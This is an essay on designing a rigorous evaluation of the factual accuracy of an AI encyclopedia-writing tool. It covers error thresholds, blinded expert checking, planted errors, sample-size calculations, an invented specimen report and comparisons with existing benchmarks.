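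Nobody can test whether Tool X "is accurate" until someone decides how accurate it needs to be. A testable version would be:

> At most 5% of the checkable claims in Tool X's articles contain an error, and at most 0.5% contain a serious one.

The evaluators should publish these limits, along with the tool's version and settings, before they see any results. The 5% limit is not strict. Abu Ahmad and colleagues extracted a median of 19 claims from paragraphs of about 200 words, so an article of 1,200 words would contain about 115 claims. A tool that just met the limit would make five or six errors per article.

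The topics should come from real requests. Cheng and colleagues describe how Google built its FACTS recall questions by starting with questions that reflected the interests of many users, then keeping the least frequent topics. This made the test harder but less like ordinary use. Evaluators of Tool X could instead sample equal numbers of well-known, moderately known and obscure topics in each field, sorted by page views.

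They could then calculate two averages, one over articles and one over readers. Suppose the error rates for the three groups are 1.9%, 3.4% and 6.1%. The average article has an error rate of 3.8%. But if 70% of readers look up well-known topics, 20% middling ones and 10% obscure ones, the average reader sees an error rate of 2.6%, and a developer would be tempted to publish only that lower figure.

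Tool X normally searches the web, so the main test should allow search. The developer could run some topics without search to measure how much the tool depends on it, but readers would learn little from those runs about the articles they see.

### What counts as an error

An evaluation can count wrong facts, wrong calculations and overstatements per claim. It needs a separate count of citation errors, because a true claim can have a bad citation, and it has to count omissions per article.

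To find omissions, specialists must list what a competent article would include before they read the tool's version. ScholarQABench, the set of literature questions published with *OpenScholar*, has such lists for 100 computer science questions, averaging 4.4 points each. Two annotators wrote separate lists for ten of the questions. When the same answers were scored against each list, excluding general criteria such as length, the two sets of scores had a correlation of only about 0.6. An omission score therefore depends a good deal on who wrote the list, so two specialists should agree on each list.

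A simple severity scale could have three levels. A minor error, such as a discovery dated one year too early, makes little difference to the reader. A moderate error leaves the reader with a false belief about the topic, for example that Mars has a thicker atmosphere than Earth. A serious error, such as a drug dose ten times too high, could cause harm or ruin an experiment if somebody acted on it. Experts will disagree about borderline cases, so the instructions should include many examples.

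### Deciding what is true

Checking each claim against its citation is not enough. *DeepResearchEval* (2026) points out that this method misses claims without citations and tests only whether cited claims match their sources. Its automatic checker searches for evidence and labels each claim right, wrong or unknown.

For Tool X, the evaluators should decide in advance which evidence counts. Reference tables would do for physical constants, and a recent systematic review would do for a medical treatment. If only one study exists, the article should make that clear. They should also set a cut-off date and, when reporting results, separate errors from claims that the evidence cannot settle.

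Two experts in the field should then mark each claim independently, and a third should settle disagreements. None of them should know whether a person or the tool wrote the claim, so the people running the evaluation must mix in claims from human-written articles and give all citations the same format.

Even specialists miss many errors. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level experts to check claims from AI-written research reports on questions in their own fields. About a quarter of the items were hidden tests with known answers, and the experts judged 87 of these 143 correctly (60.8%). Rejecting every claim would have scored 84%, because the researchers had planted errors in 120 of them. The experts therefore misjudged at least 33 of the planted errors.

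The experts became much more accurate with help, reaching 90.9% after three more rounds of reviewing verdicts and evidence from increasingly strong AI checkers. In the first of these rounds, the checker led them to correct their own mistakes on 22.4% of the hidden claims and misled them on 2.8%. Some of the improvement may have come from looking at the same claims again.

AI help could also make experts too ready to agree with it. Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues (2024), in *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge*, showed experts contradictions that an AI system had found between biology papers, along with the system's reasoning. The experts accepted 70% of them. In a separate task, experts judged claims without seeing the system's reasoning, and agreed with the system 60% of the time and with each other 76% of the time. The two tasks used different mixes of claims,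 so the results do not prove that the reasoning swayed anyone, but they are a good reason to let the two experts finish before anybody sees an AI checker's evidence. The third expert can then use that evidence to settle disagreements.

Evaluators should copy DeepFact's hidden tests, because they can use the share of planted errors that experts catch to correct the measured error rate, much like the correction for an automatic grader. If experts catch 82% of the planted errors and the third expert removes all false alarms, a measured error rate of 3.8% suggests a true rate of about 4.6% (3.8/0.82). This assumes that planted errors are about as hard to find as the tool's own errors.

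### Calculations, false premises and repeated runs

A program should recalculate every number that an article derives from other numbers, and an expert should check the inputs. The few encyclopedia articles that contain full proofs need either a formal version whose statement an expert has read, or referees like those in First Proof.

Some prompts should contain a false premise, such as a request for an article on "the Harlan–Voss effect", which does not exist, or on how antibiotics cure influenza, which they do not. Evaluators should also include real topics with unlikely names, such as the hairy ball theorem, because otherwise a tool could do well by refusing anything that sounded odd. They should report these results separately, since nobody knows how often users make such requests.

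A tool may write a different article each time it gets the same request. Running 50 of the topics three times would show how much the error rate varies between runs. The extra articles would add less information about the overall error rate than articles on new topics, because an obscure topic is likely to lead to errors in all three runs.

### Keeping the test fresh and finding a human baseline

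The developer should not know the topics in advance, and the evaluators should replace the topics after each round. *Wiki Live Challenge* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used 100 Wikipedia "Good Articles" from March to December 2025, which editors had reviewed against a set of quality criteria. The researchers plan to keep updating the collection. A new article can still describe old research, as the one on parasitic ants presumably does, but this is acceptable when testing an encyclopedia, which is supposed to contain established facts.

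A bigger problem is that a tool with web search may find the reference article and copy it. Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, found that much of Grokipedia was highly derivative of Wikipedia, although it cited many more sources that Wikipedia's editors consider unreliable. If the tool did the same, it would inherit Wikipedia's accuracy, and comparing the two would reveal little about how well the tool writes. Evaluators should therefore block the tool's access to the reference articles or measure how much its text overlaps with them.

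Wikipedia also has no full article on many obscure topics, so the evaluators would have to commission specialists to write these articles without AI. The experts who wrote 108 answers for ScholarQABench took an average of 56 minutes per answer, and the answers were only about 300 words long.

### A floor test of school-level mathematics

Tool X probably runs on a model that can solve very hard mathematics problems, but it may still put a plausible number in an article without calculating it. A floor test checks for this with mathematics that a school pupil could do.

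For example, the evaluators could ask for a paragraph about dilution in which a chemist adds water to 35 mL of a 2.4 mol/L solution until the volume reaches 210 mL. The new concentration is

$$\frac{35 \times 2.4}{210} = 0.40 \text{ mol/L}$$

A program can choose new numbers for each prompt, calculate the answer and look for it in the paragraph the model writes. The prompts could involve percentages, half-lives or unit conversions, and some should invite a wrong method. For example, a bird that flies to an island at 30 km/h and returns by the same route at 60 km/h has an average speed of 40 km/h, but a model that takes the mean of the two speeds would get 45 km/h.

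Theorems need a human marker to check whether the tool has stated the conditions. An article on surveying might say that the square of a triangle's longest side equals the sum of the squares of the other two. This is false unless the triangle has a right angle. In a triangle with sides of 2, 3 and 4, the square of the longest side is 16, while the squares of the other two add up to 13.

The tool should also do each calculation as a standalone exercise with the same numbers. If it gets both versions wrong, it can't do the calculation reliably, and readers should distrust any derived number in its articles. If it gets only the prose version wrong, it can calculate but does not do so while writing. The developer might fix this by making the tool run a program for every calculation.

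Passing the test would show much less, because it does not cover recalled facts, overstatements or citations.

### How many claims are enough?

Suppose the evaluators expect an error rate of about 5% and want a 95% margin of error of one percentage point. If the claims were independent, they would need

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.05 \times 0.95}{0.01^2} \approx 1{,}825$$

Claims from the same article are not independent, because a tool that misunderstands a topic will probably make several errors about it. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the sample size by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of claims taken from each article and ρ is the correlation between them. With 20 claims per article and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is

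$$1 + 19 \times 0.1 = 2.9$$

The evaluators then need about 5,300 claims, 20 from each of 265 articles. A long article has far more than 20 claims, so they should choose the 20 at random.

The correlation of 0.1 is a guess. Zhao and colleagues found a similar figure for biographies, but it leaves out differences between texts, which matter here. A pilot study should estimate the correlation, because a higher value would make the evaluation much more expensive.

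| Claims per article | Articles and claims needed if ρ = 0.1 | Articles and claims needed if ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,825 and 1,825 | 1,825 and 1,825 |
| 5 | 511 and 2,555 | 803 and 4,015 |
| 10 | 347 and 3,470 | 676 and 6,760 |
| 20 | 265 and 5,300 | 612 and 12,240 |

Even the full sample is too small to reveal much about individual fields. If the 265 articles cover five fields equally, the margin of error for each is about 2.2 points, so only large differences between fields would be detectable.

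With this sample's margin of one point, a tool would also need a measured rate below about 4.0% to prove that it meets a 5% limit.

Finding no errors in a small sample does not show that the true error rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in 300 independent claims is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is about 1%, so a rate near 1% is still plausible. If the 300 claims came from only 15 articles, with a correlation of 0.1 between errors in the same article, they would provide about as much information as 100 independent claims, and a rate of nearly 3% would be plausible.

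### A specimen report

All the numbers in this report are invented.

**Tool X, version 3. Web search on; 265 topics in five fields; 20 claims per article; two blinded experts per claim and a third for disagreements.**

| Measure | Count | Rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claims with an error | 201 of 5,300 | 3.8% (3.0–4.8) |
| – wrong fact | 100 | 1.9% (1.4–2.6) |
| – wrong calculation | 20 | 0.4% (0.2–0.8) |
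| – overstatement | 81 | 1.5% (1.1–2.2) |
| Serious errors | 18 of 5,300 | 0.3% (0.2–0.7) |
| Claims the experts could not settle | 106 of 5,300 | 2.0% (1.5–2.7) |
| Errors on well-known topics | 33 of 1,760 | 1.9% (1.1–3.3) |
| Errors on obscure topics | 109 of 1,780 | 6.1% (4.5–8.3) |
| Citations that failed | 168 of 2,400 | 7.0% (5.7–8.5) |
| Articles with a serious omission | 24 of 265 | 9.1% (6.2–13.1) |
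| Errors in human-written articles | 92 of 2,000 | 4.6% (3.3–6.4) |
| False premises accepted | 9 of 60 | 15% (8–26) |
| School-level calculations wrong in prose | 8 of 400 | 2.0% (1.0–3.9) |
| The same calculations wrong as exercises | 1 of 400 | 0.3% (0.0–1.4) |
| Planted errors that the experts caught | 82 of 100 | 82% (73–88) |
| **Error rate corrected for missed errors** | – | **4.6% (3.5–5.8)** |

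**Error rates in three runs on 50 topics:** 3.6%, 3.9% and 4.4%.

**Error limit of 5%:** not shown. **Serious-error limit of 0.5%:** not shown.

Without the planted errors, the evaluators would have announced that Tool X met the 5% limit, because the top of the uncorrected interval is 4.8%. The top of the corrected interval is 5.8%, which is over the limit. The unsettled claims add more doubt, since the uncorrected rate itself would be 5.8% if all of them were false.

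The tool's measured error rate is 0.8 points lower than the human writers', but the margin of error on that difference is about 1.8 points, so the evaluators can't tell which is more accurate. The floor test has a clearer result. The tool got eight calculations wrong in prose but only one as an exercise, so it can usually do the mathematics but sometimes doesn't do it while writing.

### How existing evaluations compare

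The study by Skarlinski and colleagues at FutureHouse comes closest to testing an encyclopedia tool. FutureHouse built WikiCrow, a system that searches the scientific literature and writes articles about human genes. WikiCrow wrote 240 articles on genes that already had Wikipedia articles, and experts who did not know the source marked 375 statements from the two sets. Of the statements valid for grading, the study reported that 83.0% of WikiCrow's had a citation that supported them, compared with 61.5% of Wikipedia's.

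The researchers concluded that WikiCrow was significantly more accurate than Wikipedia. But their measure counts a true statement without a citation as a failure, and 13.6% of Wikipedia's statements had no citation. The researchers also sorted the unsupported statements by cause. Reasoning problems, such as contradicting a source or going beyond it, affected 12 of WikiCrow's 171 statements (7%) and 26 of Wikipedia's 169 (15%). This comparison still favours WikiCrow, though the category can include true statements that none of the cited sources support. The study covers only genes and excluded those with very short Wikipedia articles, so it provides little evidence about the most obscure topics.

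ScholarQABench covers a broader range of questions but tests accuracy less well. The journal *Nature* has accepted the paper that introduced it, according to Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026). Nature Asia (2026) reports that OpenScholar's answers were "more helpful" than those of experts around 50% to 70% of the time. Sixteen experts compared whole answers for organisation, coverage, relevance and usefulness, and spent about five minutes on each comparison, so they can't have checked many claims.

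The OpenScholar answers were also at least twice as long as the human ones. Length does not seem to explain their success, because experts still preferred a shortened version to the human answer, or rated the two equal, for 75% of 50 questions. But one answer can cover more material than another and also contain more errors.

Researchers still use ScholarQABench. *Local-to-Global Sentence-Level Graph Reranking for Scientific Synthesis* (2026) lists ROUGE-L among the benchmark's scoring methods, for one set of long answers about computer science papers. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that an answer shares, in order, with a reference answer. A 20-word answer that matches the reference except for saying "80%" instead of "8%" still shares 19 words and scores 0.95.

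In Wang and colleagues' test, Gemini 2.5 Pro's research agent covered more of the facts in the Wikipedia articles than any other system, but still only 31%. Depending on the system, between 8% and 25% of the statements conflicted with Wikipedia. The researchers used Gemini models as judges, and an agent based on Gemini 3 Pro received the highest score for writing. The score may be deserved, but it would have been more convincing if models from several companies had done the judging.

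| Evaluation | Who marks the text | Evidence | Checks for omissions | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skarlinski and colleagues | Blinded experts, by statement | Cited sources | No | Wikipedia |
| ScholarQABench | Programs; experts for 108 questions | Cited passages, reference answers | Yes, for 100 questions | 108 expert answers |
| DeepFact | Experts, later with AI help | Wider scientific literature | No | No |
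| Wiki Live Challenge | Gemini models | Wikipedia, cited sources | Yes | Wikipedia |

DeepFact has the best evidence standard, and its researchers will revise its verdicts as better evidence appears. Its topics are the closest to real use, because the experts proposed questions from their own research. However, it can't give an error rate for whole reports, because the experts checked claims that were especially important or likely to be wrong. Of the claims without planted errors, 27% were unsupported, and the share would presumably have been lower in a random sample.

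First Proof is a better example of how to keep a test secret and independent, although it covers only mathematics. Howlett reports that philanthropic foundations and unrestricted donations from AI companies funded the June round. Anthropic, one of the donors, did not enter a model.

### What it would cost, and what a small team should keep

The main cost is expert time. Huang and colleagues needed more than 400 expert-hours for 944 claims, or about 25 minutes per claim. The first independent check took about two thirds of that, or 17 minutes. At 17 minutes per claim, two experts each marking 5,300 claims would need about 3,000 hours in total. At an assumed $60 an hour, that would cost $180,000, not including the third expert and the human-written articles. This estimate may be high, because DeepFact's claims were harder than those in a typical encyclopedia article.

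WikiCrow's articles cost an average of $4.48 each in 2024, so 265 would cost only about $1,200. It therefore makes sense to generate more articles and check fewer claims in each. If the experts checked five claims from each of 511 articles, they would need only about 1,450 hours for the same precision. Some of that saving would disappear because they would have to get to know nearly twice as many topics and write more lists for the omission check.

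Automatic checkers cost much less than experts but are not accurate enough to replace them. DeepFact's own checker, using GPT-4.1, cost $1.16 per claim and agreed with the benchmark's verdicts on 83.4% of claims, compared with 52.5% for VeriScore. The comparison favours DeepFact's checker, because versions of it had helped the experts revise those verdicts. It also rejected about 12% of the claims that the benchmark classed as supported. In a sample of 5,300 claims of which 5% were false, it would reject about 590 correct claims, more than twice the number of actual errors. Its best use is to find evidence for the third expert.

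A small team could check five random claims from each of 100 articles. One expert would mark all 500 claims along with 50 planted errors, and a second would mark 100 of the same claims to measure disagreement. This would take about 185 hours and cost roughly $11,000. If errors in the same article had a correlation of 0.1, a measured error rate of 5% would have a margin of error of about 2.3 percentage points, small enough to distinguish a tool with a 5% error rate from one with 10%.

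The team should keep the random sampling, the blinding and the planted errors, because without them a larger sample would only make a wrong estimate more precise. It should also keep the calculations in the floor test, which a program can mark at almost no cost. It could drop the comparison between fields and the repeated runs, and use existing Wikipedia articles instead of commissioning new ones.

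A small team can't show that serious errors are very rare. Even if it found none in 500 claims, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 0.8%, which is above the limit of 0.5%. If two teams used the same rules on different topics and published all their marks, they could combine their results and lower that figure to about 0.4%.
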